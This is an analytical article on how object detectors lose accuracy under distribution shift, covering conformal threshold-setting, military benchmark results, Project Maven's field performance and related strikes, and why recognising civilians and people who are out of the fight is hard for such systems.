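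The method also predicts mAP rather than the share of people missed at the threshold in use. The formula holds only if the two patterns relate to accuracy in the new city as they did in the datasets used to derive it. A detector that confidently mistakes mannequins for people would produce tight clusters of confident boxes, which would raise the predicted mAP.

The method of O'Brien and colleagues, which counts unfamiliar images as "unknown", produced the most accurate forecasts available in 13 of 15 tests on pedestrians, skin cancer and animals. But the pedestrian tests used images already cropped around each person, so these forecasts also leave out anyone for whom a detector proposes no box.

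False alarms are easier to estimate than misses. If a reported box has a calibrated probability *p* of being real, it adds 1 − *p* to the expected number of false alarms, and the system can keep a running total. Taylor and colleagues include such a total in their design. It depends on the calibration, which was less accurate in real fog, where 17% of the boxes with a probability of about 9% were real. Missed people have no boxes to add up, so a limit on misses has to come from labelled images.

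### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues set such a limit with a method called conformal risk control. The user chooses a miss budget α, say 20%, and collects *n* labelled images from one kind of weather. For each threshold τ, let *R*(τ) be the share of objects missed in an image, averaged over the *n* images. The system then uses the highest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(τ) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

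The expected share of objects missed in the next image from the same weather is then at most α for any detector and any finite *n*.

The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the next image is already in the collection, making *n* + 1 in all, and the user picks the highest threshold that keeps the average miss share over all of them within α. If each image is equally likely to be the new one, the new image's expected miss share is also within α. In reality, its miss share is unknown but cannot exceed 1, so the formula uses 1, which gives the term 1/(*n* + 1). This can only lower the threshold, and a lower threshold never increases the misses.

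The allowance for the unknown image shrinks as the collection grows. With a budget of 20%, the measured miss share can be at most 19.4% for 128 images and 11.1% for 9 images, and it must be zero for 4.

Taylor and colleagues tried this on 889 real photographs from DAWN, using half of each weather group to set the threshold and the other half to test it, in 200 random splits. One threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand missed 18.8% to 19.4% and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. The method limits misses but not false boxes, and at night on BDD100K the same limit on misses produced up to 117 false boxes per image.

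Between 11% and 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, so no threshold could guarantee missing at most 10% of objects. Separate thresholds also made little difference for a user willing to accept a fixed number of false alarms per avoided miss. With errors weighted at that rate, the combined total of misses and false alarms was within 3% of the total for a single threshold.

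The guarantee also applies only to an average over images, so the detector can miss everyone in one image if it does well in others. It pools people with vehicles, so in a street where one object in three is a person, a detector that misses 40% of the people and 10% of the vehicles still meets a 20% limit. The system also has to identify the current weather, and Taylor and colleagues' attempts to do this from the camera alone did not reliably pick out fog.

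### When the guarantee lapses

The proof assumes that the new image is as likely as any other to have been in the calibration set, a condition called exchangeability. A change of place or weather breaks it. Because the miss share lies between 0 and 1, the damage has a limit:

expected miss share ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

Here P is the distribution of the calibration images and Q is the distribution of the new images. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of images. If α is 20% and the distance is 0.3, the detector's miss rate may be as high as 50%.

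In practice nobody knows this distance. Like the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it can also reach its maximum because of a trivial difference between the images, which makes the guarantee useless.

A threshold set on daytime fog photographs is not guaranteed to keep the detector's misses within the chosen limit at night, in denser fog, or in the same fog seen through a wider lens. A patrol that spends an hour in one dense bank of fog also does not encounter a random sample of foggy images, so its detector may miss far more people than the limit allows throughout that hour.

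Fine-tuning the detector to recover accuracy also invalidates the guarantee, because it changes every score. Users who retrain a detector in the field, as the American military has done with its Maven system, would have to set the thresholds again after each update. They would need labelled images that were not used in the retraining, because a detector usually does better on images it has just trained on than on new ones from the same street.

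## Military trials and combat reports

Armed forces rarely publish accuracy figures for their detectors, and those that become public seldom come with a definition of accuracy. The main exception is a European trial that ran standard detectors on labelled military footage. The rest of the evidence comes from officials' accounts of tests, a journalist's history of the American programme Project Maven, and records of air strikes. Most of the figures are for missiles, tanks or objects in general, so they do not show what share of people a detector would miss.

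### Public detectors on military footage

STORE, a European Defence Fund project, is building a shared database of military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used part of it to test whether an army could rely on detectors that anyone can download. They tested six YOLO models and two transformers, RT-DETR and D-FINE. The test set had 3,316 frames from 80 videos, with 5,414 boxes around people and 5,269 around vehicles. Some frames show snow or rain, and trees partly hide some of the people and vehicles. Only the project's partners have the footage, so the public detectors cannot have been trained on it.

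Liezenga and colleagues tested each detector as downloaded, then trained it further on VisDrone, a set of images of Chinese cities taken by civilian drones, and tested it again. The table gives average precision (AP) for people and vehicles together, at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | From the air, as downloaded | From the air, after VisDrone | From the ground, as downloaded | From the ground, after VisDrone |
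|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 15.4 | 18.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 | 19.2 | 28.3 | 14.6 |
| D-FINE | 16.9 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| RT-DETR, medium | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| RT-DETR, large | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |

No detector scored as high as 30 from either viewpoint. Training on drone images raised every detector's score from the air but lowered it from the ground, where YOLO11 lost 60% of its score. This looks like the catastrophic forgetting seen in other fine-tuning experiments, and keeping ground-level images in the training data might have prevented some of it. An army could also keep separate versions of a detector for drones and vehicles, since it knows which is carrying the camera.

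The gap between air and ground scores is harder to interpret because the two sets of footage differ in landscape and weather as well as viewpoint. All the aerial footage comes from a military site in France, and all the ground footage from a test site in Norway. The aerial scores also come from only 13 videos, and frames from the same video tend to show the same few people and vehicles.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. That is plausible, because training on a target dataset has greatly raised scores elsewhere, including Grounding DINO's on crowd images. But no detector in the STORE study was trained on STORE images, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from distribution shift and how much from footage that would be hard for any detector.

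Labelling rules also occasionally lowered the scores over differences that would hardly matter to an operator looking for tanks. The annotators' boxes include a tank's gun barrel, but some of the detectors' boxes left it out. If the barrel takes up a quarter of the tank's length in the image, a box without it has an intersection over union of 0.75. That passes the 0.5 limit but fails the four strictest of the ten limits used in the averaged score.

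### Large and small figures

Most of the STORE scores combine people with vehicles, but Liezenga and colleagues report one result for people alone. Every downloaded detector had an AP (averaged over overlap limits from 0.50 to 0.95) of at least 58 for people who appeared large in the image. This was the only task on which any detector exceeded 60. No detector reached 10 on small objects seen from the air, even after training on drone images. For people and vehicles together, from both viewpoints, the large RT-DETR had an AP of 54.9 for large objects, 25.0 for medium ones and 7.7 for small ones.

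The study defines size by the area of the box, with "large" meaning more than 96 × 96 pixels and "small" less than 32 × 32. If a person's box is 0.41 times as wide as it is high, a "large" person is at least 150 pixels tall and a "small" one less than 50. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, someone 1.7 metres tall is large within about 11 metres of the camera and small beyond 34 metres. The good result for people therefore applies to those near the camera or seen through a long lens, while a surveillance drone will often record people at much smaller sizes.

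Some of the loss on small figures may be avoidable. Liezenga and colleagues set every detector's input size to 640 × 640 pixels. If a camera's frame is 1,920 pixels wide, this shrinks a person 50 pixels tall to about 17. Larger inputs raised the AP for pedestrians in Turkcan and colleagues' Manhattan experiment and might help here too, though they would slow processing.

The extra training also reduced accuracy on large objects, from 53.4 to 16.1 for YOLO11 and from 54.9 to 39.7 for the large RT-DETR. The researchers mapped VisDrone's "pedestrian" class to "person" and mention no use of its separate "people" class, which covers people who are not standing or walking. If they left that class out, the detectors learned to treat a crouching or seated person as background, which would be a further risk in military use.

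The study did not test whether a detector can tell soldiers from civilians. It also merged tanks, troop carriers, cars and vans into a single vehicle class, so a human operator would still have to judge what each box contained.

### An Air Force test with missiles

Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program to Defense One in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor aimed at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that after the change the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%.

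A user who trusted that confidence would expect about 10 wrong answers in 100 and get about 75. The gap of 65 percentage points is far larger than any calibration error Diet and colleagues measured when they tested image classifiers under new conditions. Raising the operating threshold would not have helped much if most of the wrong answers had high scores.

The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which change made the program less accurate. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not say how many images were tested, define "accurate" or give a score for the original conditions, in which the program reportedly performed well. Air Force Times dates the test to 2021 and says the 25% result came "in real conditions", but Simpson described an experiment with a second sensor, not combat. The test is evidence of overconfidence after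 a change of view, but it involved no people, so it does not show how many people a detector misses.

According to the same article, military training data tends to lack variety. An armed force may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, because other views had no use on the battlefield. A carmaker can collect more pictures of pedestrians by sending out a car with a camera, but an armed force can't collect pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles that way.

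### Project Maven's first models

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with neural networks. According to Allen (2017), a team of analysts working around the clock could examine only a fraction of the video from one drone. People labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and project staff hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. They needed that many to cover different altitudes, viewing angles, resolutions and densities of objects. Analysts received the first models in early December 2017.

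Allen wrote that same month that the models were earning strong praise from their users. *Project Maven* (2026), a later and much more detailed history by Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, is less flattering. It draws on interviews with hundreds of people. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), adds that early models labelled clouds as flying school buses and mistook trees for people in Afghanistan in 2018.

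Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven's models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. If so, unfamiliar terrain may not explain their failures there. Poor labels are another possible cause. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the first annotators were military volunteers whose work was inconsistent, and that some scrawled expletives on the images they were meant to label.

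The book's figures are evidence that terrain affects accuracy. The first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article that cites the book. The figures are not specific to Somalia.

Project Maven's developers planned to refine their first algorithm during field testing, then extend it to larger drones and eventually to satellites, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Each extension would change the camera and the altitude, causing a new distribution shift.

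### From desert to jungle and snow

*Point, click, destroy* gives the figure closest to person detection, reporting that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines. The background was dry, yellowish ground in Afghanistan and dense green jungle in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy had collapsed to 30% or lower.

Neither account defines success or accuracy. If the figures are recall, the models missed 30 of every 100 people or objects in Afghanistan and 70 in the Philippines. If they are precision, 30% of the boxes were wrong in Afghanistan and 70% in the Philippines, and the number of misses is unknown. It is also unclear whether the figures cover only people. Manson said that the objects in the Philippines also differed, so the green background was not the only change.

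Shortcut learning could produce a fall of this size. A model trained on footage shot over bare ground might learn to detect dark shapes on a pale, even surface, which would fail in front of foliage. But jungle also hides parts of people's bodies, which removes information that any model would need. Retraining on labelled jungle footage would help separate the two explanations, but the published accounts include no score from such a test.

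The United States began using Maven to support Ukrainian forces in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the models couldn't recognise tanks or objects in the snow. They also couldn't recognise tanks that had lost their turrets, which made it impossible to assess battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Tanks differ from people in size, shape and heat, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many people a detector would miss in winter.

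Comparisons between models and human analysts also need care. Manson said that Maven's team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy. Some of the team also objected that models and analysts do different tasks, since a model can scan far more territory than any person and pass on what it finds for checking. An analyst who is more accurate on a single image may therefore still find fewer tanks in a day.

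The clearest report of detectors regaining accuracy also comes from Ukraine. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They then had companies such as Microsoft retrain the algorithms overnight, Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She told The Wire China that the detection scores began to recover, though this took time. If the retrained models were tested on new images, the recovery means the old models had missed usable detail in the satellite pictures. But the gain may not have carried over to other roads if the test images showed the same column of tanks as the training images.

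Retraining did not remove the false alarms. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, a system that found 6 of the 10 tanks in an area of 25 square kilometres would also produce 250 false detections, so about 2% of its detections would be correct. The percentage would be much higher in an area crowded with tanks, which is one reason a precision figure from one front is a poor guide to precision on another.

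Such a system depends on people to discard false detections. Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, the American unit that ran the effort, passed the Ukrainians 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer described quickly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions, one after another. An officer with a few seconds per detection has little chance to notice when a model trained elsewhere starts making a new kind of mistake, though the pace does not prove that the checks were careless.

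The programme has since moved to the sea, where the United States began collecting images of Chinese ships in 2023. Manson told The Wire China that a model had recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the country's top general, but that accuracy remained lower than anyone wanted despite enormous amounts of data. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. In the podcast interview, she said that automatic target recognition on drones had not been successful. Low accuracy is not the only reason, as she also cited late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different drones.

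### People whom analysts missed

The same sources describe Maven finding people whom humans missed or were slow to notice. Kraus reports that during a live American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. *Point, click, destroy* describes a drone strike that was about to begin when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

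The shepherd's case matters more for civilian protection, because a faster warning could have given the crew more time to call off the strike. But it is a single clip, replayed after the event, and the review does not mention how many false boxes Maven drew on it. A detector can also find a person quickly while missing them in most images. If it finds a person in only 10% of images, and its misses are unrelated, it has a 96% chance of finding them at least once in 30 images, or about one second of video. In practice, a detector that misses a person in one image tends to miss them in the next, so the chance would be lower.

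Even a detector that misses most people can find some whom analysts miss. Suppose 100 people are in view, the analysts find 70, and the detector has a 30% chance of finding each person, whether or not the analysts do. It should find 9 of the 30 people the analysts missed, leaving 21 unfound. The gain shrinks if both tend to miss the same people, such as those under trees, and the analysts must also spend time rejecting false detections.

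In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who argued that they would have lived if resistance at Google, which left the project after staff protests, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The strike shows that people make fatal identification errors without a detector, but nobody has published the result of running one on that video, so it is unclear whether a detector would have prevented the strike. Even if one had found the people near the target, the crew would still have had to judge them correctly.

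### The Barisha strike

To attribute a wrongful strike to distribution shift, an investigator would have to show that a detector's output influenced the decision, that the output was wrong, and that the same detector would probably have been right in conditions like those of its training data. None of the published accounts of strikes linked to Maven establishes all three.

The most detailed account concerns the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home about 300 metres away when Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters hit the vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and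 some of the use of his left hand. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly reported a vehicle, and the error was the judgement that the people inside were a threat. Better recall could not have prevented that error, and the men might have been spared if the detector had missed the vehicle. The case is therefore evidence about how commanders act on correct detections, not about how detectors lose accuracy in new places.

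A later case has a firmer official link to Maven. In February 2024 American aircraft struck targets in Iraq, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said computer vision had helped identify them. According to Airwars, this was the American military's first such public statement about individual strikes. Local reports put the civilian death toll at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The statement shows that Maven contributed to the choice of targets, but not that it made a false detection or failed to detect the student.

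### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation also compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The table gives the Airwars counts as reported by Bot Mutiny, and deaths per strike calculated from those counts.

| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
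| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 or so correspond to the higher number of deaths per strike. Maven could also have contributed to the increase in strikes, because one of its aims was to find more targets.

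The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, could be due to chance. The difference is 5.7 percentage points, and with 64 and 153 strikes its standard error is about 5.4 points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because this calculation treats the strikes as independent and several may have belonged to one operation.

A change in the rules is the most obvious rival explanation. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, who then headed American special operations in Africa, told the outlet that the burden of proof for choosing targets had changed dramatically. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* also reports that air strikes rose sharply after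 the directive. Bot Mutiny adds that, in the same period, lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes and the military used more private contractors.

Researchers could separate some of these effects by looking at March to December 2017, when the looser rules probably applied but Maven had not yet arrived. If civilian deaths per strike rose in those nine months and then stayed level, the rules would be the likelier cause. If they rose only after December, the evidence that Maven contributed would be stronger, though not conclusive. The published comparison counts those nine months in the "before" period, along with the earlier period of stricter rules.

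Another difficulty is that crews did not begin to rely on Maven as soon as it arrived. The special operators first disconnected the software, so some strikes in the "after" period probably took place without it. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi's article acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases.

The article also claims, more cautiously, that no evidence shows Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures are consistent with that claim, but they cannot show that Maven increased harm. Palantir, the company behind Maven's main software platform, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the statement Bot Mutiny quotes contains no figures to support this.

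The counts also contain no information about distribution shift, because they cover strikes and casualties, not detection boxes, confidence thresholds or people the detector missed. If Maven's models did train on Somali footage, Somalia is a weaker test of unfamiliar surroundings than the Philippines or Ukraine.

### The school in Minab

A strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab in February 2026 killed nearly 200 adults and children, according to Inside Story. By then the Maven Smart System was supporting the American campaign against Iran. The platform has grown well beyond the detectors of 2017, and Manson said in the podcast interview that it combines about 179 data feeds, including intercepted signals as well as images. A target can therefore enter the system without a detector finding it in an image.

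Press reports attribute the Minab strike largely to outdated intelligence. The Decoder, drawing on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes ageing target databases and a missed note that identified the building as a school. Inside Story considers another possibility, that the targeting system worked as intended and the United States accepted a high risk to civilians in order to hit an important military target.

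If the database was out of date, the error resembles concept shift, because a building can look the same from above after its use has changed. But the error was in a written record, not in a model's reading of an image, so a person detector with perfect recall would not have corrected it, and might not have run on images of the site. Air Force Times discusses Minab and the Air Force's missile test in the same article, but the two failures call for different remedies. More varied training images might have improved the missile program. For the target databases, The Decoder reports that some experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps to flag conflicting entries for human review.

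## From finding a person to telling a combatant from a civilian

Telling a combatant from a civilian is harder than finding a person because people's legal status can change without a visible sign, just as a building can become a school without looking any different from above. A fighter who changes into jeans is still a fighter, but one who passes out from blood loss gains legal protection. A system that tries to make this distinction needs a second model, called a classifier, to label each person the detector finds. The classifier can't label anyone the detector missed, and it adds its own errors.

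### What a camera can record about status

In a war between states, a person's status depends mainly on membership of the armed forces. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an August 2025 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that in a war against an armed group, status depends on what people do and on their function in the group. A camera records only signs that often accompany membership or function, and any of these signs can make a civilian look like a fighter or a fighter look like a civilian.

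| Visible sign | Fighters who may lack it | Protected people who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Insurgents in everyday clothes | Military medics, soldiers who have surrendered |
| Weapon | A lookout with a telephone | Hunters, wedding guests firing into the air |
| Posture or movement | A fighter resting in a café | A resident crouching behind a wall to avoid gunfire |
| Place | A fighter visiting a market | A family living next to a barracks |

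The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons that nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm (Suchman, 2016, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*). The law doesn't supply one either, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

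Training a neural network to tell combatants from civilians takes no written definition, but it does require people to label example images. An annotator who sees only the image can record only whether a person looks like a fighter. If the test images are labelled the same way, the classifier can score well by reproducing the annotators' guesses. Reliable labels need outside evidence, such as a later identification of the person, which is much harder to obtain than a box drawn around a figure.

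Some classification errors are unavoidable even with perfect labels. Suppose that 70% of the men carrying rifles in a market are civilian guards and 30% are fighters, and that they look and behave alike. A classifier makes the fewest mistakes by labelling them all as civilians, which is wrong 30% of the time. A sharper image does not help, because nothing visible distinguishes the two groups. If most such men in the next town are fighters, men with the same appearance should be labelled as combatants there. This change in the correct label is called concept shift, and no single model that uses only the image can do well in both towns.

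### A worked example with 1,000 people

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of combatants and wrongly flags 2% of civilians. These rates are invented, and the example assumes that the detector has found everyone. The table shows the classifier's results for 1,000 people in four situations.

| Situation | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% are combatants, clear images | 180 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 92% |
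| 2% are combatants, clear images | 18 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 48% |
| 2% are combatants, poor images | 14 of 20 | about 59 of 980 | 19% |
| 2% are combatants, clear images, half of them in civilian clothes | about 9 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 32% |

The fall from 92% to 48% is due entirely to prior shift. The classifier's error rates for combatants and civilians are unchanged, but civilians now outnumber combatants by 49 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so it flags more civilians than combatants even though it flags only a small share of civilians.

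Covariate shift causes the fall from 48% to 19%. Fog, darkness or distance makes combatants and civilians harder to tell apart. Under the example's assumptions, the classifier then flags only 70% of combatants and wrongly flags 6% of civilians. Better images could reverse this loss.

The last row shows concept shift. Ten of the 20 combatants have changed into civilian clothes, and the classifier flags them no more often than it flags civilians. The images are as clear as in the second row, but 32% of the flags are correct instead of 48%, and the classifier misses 11 combatants instead of 2. If the images are also poor, about 11% of the flags are correct.

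A short formula separates these effects. If π is the share of combatants, *r* the share of combatants flagged and *f* the share of civilians flagged, then

correct flags / wrong flags = [π / (1 − π)] × (*r* / *f*)

The first factor depends only on the proportion of combatants to civilians in the street, and the second only on how well the classifier separates the two groups. With π at 20%, the ratio is 0.25 × 45, or about 11 correct flags for each wrong one. To keep that ratio when π falls to 2%, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.16% of civilians, a twelfth of its original rate.

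An army that tested this classifier on footage from a front line could truthfully report that 92% of the classifier's flags were correct. That figure would not apply to a city behind the front, and the army could not easily adjust it for the city, because armies seldom know what share of a city's people are combatants.

### Civilians missed and civilians misclassified

When the detector misses a civilian, the planners of an attack may leave that person out of their estimate of civilian harm. Suppose the detector finds 12 civilians near a target. If its recall there is 0.6, the true number is probably about 20, and a planner who knows the recall can correct the count. But if the planner knows only that recall in the new conditions is between 0.3 and 0.8, the true number could be anywhere from 15 to 40. The correction also leaves out everyone indoors. It would probably undercount children too,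 because audits of ordinary detectors show that they miss children more often than adults.

When the classifier labels a civilian as a combatant, that person may become the target. An autonomous weapon could attack at once. SIPRI notes that when a system only advises, the harm occurs if the user acts on the wrong advice.

A civilian misclassified as a fighter is also left out of the estimate of civilian harm. Suppose a system reports three fighters and two civilians in a courtyard, but two of the "fighters" are civilians. The courtyard actually holds one fighter and four civilians. The system has overcounted the fighters and undercounted the civilians, and both errors make an attack look more acceptable.

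Counting people therefore calls for a low threshold, so that planners overlook fewer civilians, while flagging combatants calls for a high one, to reduce the risk that they attack civilians by mistake. But a low threshold also produces more false detections, and planners may start to disregard the count if reported crowds often turn out to be bins and signposts.

### Assumptions about who is a fighter

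Where fighters wear no uniform, developers have to choose other signs of who is a combatant, and the system can then treat a local custom as evidence of hostility. Bruun and Bo's summary of their SIPRI study, *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), gives two examples. A system might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Or it might learn that groups of armed men are targets, and then flag a hunting party.

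A system trained on few or no images of wheelchair users may fail to detect them. According to SIPRI, a system that analyses behaviour may also classify shouting, or a lack of response, as hostile when the person has a psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairment. War makes both problems more common. SIPRI cites figures that put the share of people with disabilities at around 16% in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict, so a dataset collected before a war can become outdated because of it.

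These cases come from earlier literature, interviews and a workshop at which experts discussed invented scenarios. They describe plausible ways a system could fail, but not how often any real system has failed in these ways. The obvious remedy is more data on the local population, but Bruun and Bo point out that an army would have to collect more information about civilians, which could mean more surveillance of them.

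Being a man of a certain age is an especially crude sign that someone is a combatant. SIPRI's *Bias in Military AI* (2024), a background paper for the same project, cites research on the practice of assuming that such men in a given location are lawful targets. Some of that research dates from 2013, so the practice predates modern AI. In the worked example's city, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people are men of that age, including all 20 combatants. A rule that flags all 300 catches every combatant, but about 93% of its flags are wrong.

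Software can make such a rule seem precise. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account of a strike, a program labels four people loading crates as "military-aged males" based on their size and gait. Even if the label is correct for all four, it doesn't show that any of them is a fighter.

Checking only a person's sex is also a weak safeguard after a system has chosen a target. *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025), a talk by the director of a disarmament campaign group, relays press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected militants. According to those reports, the human check on its targets amounted to confirming that the person was male. If a system already flags mostly men, such a check removes hardly any of its wrong flags.

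### Surrender and injury

Combatants can lose their status as lawful targets within seconds. Article 41 of the 1977 protocol, which Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, set out in full, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. It covers three groups:

- people in the power of the opposing side;
- people who clearly express an intention to surrender;
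- people whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves.

The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It applies when an attacker should recognise the person's condition, even if the attacker fails to do so.

Umbrello and Wood point out that the law protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. From a drone, both may be motionless figures lying down. They also describe a tank brigade that meets enemy infantry in open desert. Because the infantrymen's rifles cannot harm the tanks and they have no visible way to call for help, Umbrello and Wood argue that they could count as out of the fight. If vulnerable foot soldiers accompany the tanks, the infantrymen remain lawful targets, yet they would look the same in an image. This example is less clear than that of the unconscious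 soldier, since armies often attack soldiers who cannot hit back, and Umbrello and Wood accept that their reading of the law is open to dispute.

Surrender is easier to see than helplessness, but it has no standard form. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, notes that the law gives no comprehensive guidance on which signals express an intention to surrender. Participants in SIPRI's workshop considered a hypothetical loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) whose software holds fire when it detects arms raised above the head. Several objected that gestures of surrender vary with culture and context. Even where raised arms do mean surrender, a man with a broken arm cannot make the gesture, and to a camera directly overhead, raised arms appear end-on, as small shapes beside the head.

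People have recognised surrenders through a drone's camera. DroneXL's *Drones of Mercy* (2023), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Russian soldier who pleaded with a Ukrainian drone. His plea reached a brigade's control centre, where a colonel ordered the unit to try to take him alive. The case shows that a person can understand a surrender over a video link, but it does not show that software could have done so.

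Software would need many examples to learn from, and SIPRI notes that datasets often have too few images of people who are out of the fight. Researchers can hire actors, but they have to use different actors for training and testing. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, examined a drone system with a reported accuracy above 99% on ten rescue gestures. Its developers, Liu and Szirányi, had filmed six people and put a random 10% of the samples in the test set, so the network had already trained on everyone in that set. Varga did not measure the system's accuracy on new people. Training on five people and testing on the sixth, repeated until each person had been left out once, would give a first estimate.

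Tests of injury recognition also rely on acting. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system to help medics assess their own side's casualties from drone video and chest-worn sensors. Healthy cadets acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping and a collapse, and also crawled and ran as uninjured soldiers. Because the sensors recorded healthy heart and breathing rates, the researchers altered some of these readings to resemble those of injured people, using a model trained on hospital patients' records. The system identified the six actions with 85.7% accuracy.

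That figure would not apply to an enemy deciding whether to attack. The enemy would have no data from the chest sensors, and the six categories do not match the legal ones. A soldier with a limp may still be able to fight and so remain a lawful target. A soldier crawling away with a shattered leg may be unable to defend himself, but his movement resembles movements the system classes as "uninjured".

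### Protective emblems and electronic signals

A standard emblem is easier to recognise than a person's condition. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows Faster R-CNN finding Red Cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. This is ordinary object detection, so fog, darkness and distance should limit it as they limit other object detection. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cross one metre wide is only 2 pixels wide at 500 metres.

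An emblem is evidence that people are protected, but most civilians wear none, so its absence is little evidence that they are unprotected. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes two additions. Hospitals would broadcast a protective signal by radar or radio, which a weapon could receive when it could not detect a painted cross. For people on the move, a network would classify posture in colour and thermal images, and the weapon would then abort its attack or refer the decision to an operator. Hinck and colleagues suggest collecting training footage from the internet, but they report no test. They also note that the network would have to distinguish the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush, who can look much the same from above.

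They also suggest putting a radio tag in every portable weapon, so that a drone could treat anyone without a tag as protected. Every manufacturer would have to take part, and armies would have to fit tags to all existing weapons. Even then, a tag would show only that someone has a weapon, not whether they are a combatant, so the system would protect a fighter with a home-made bomb but not a hunter with a tagged rifle.

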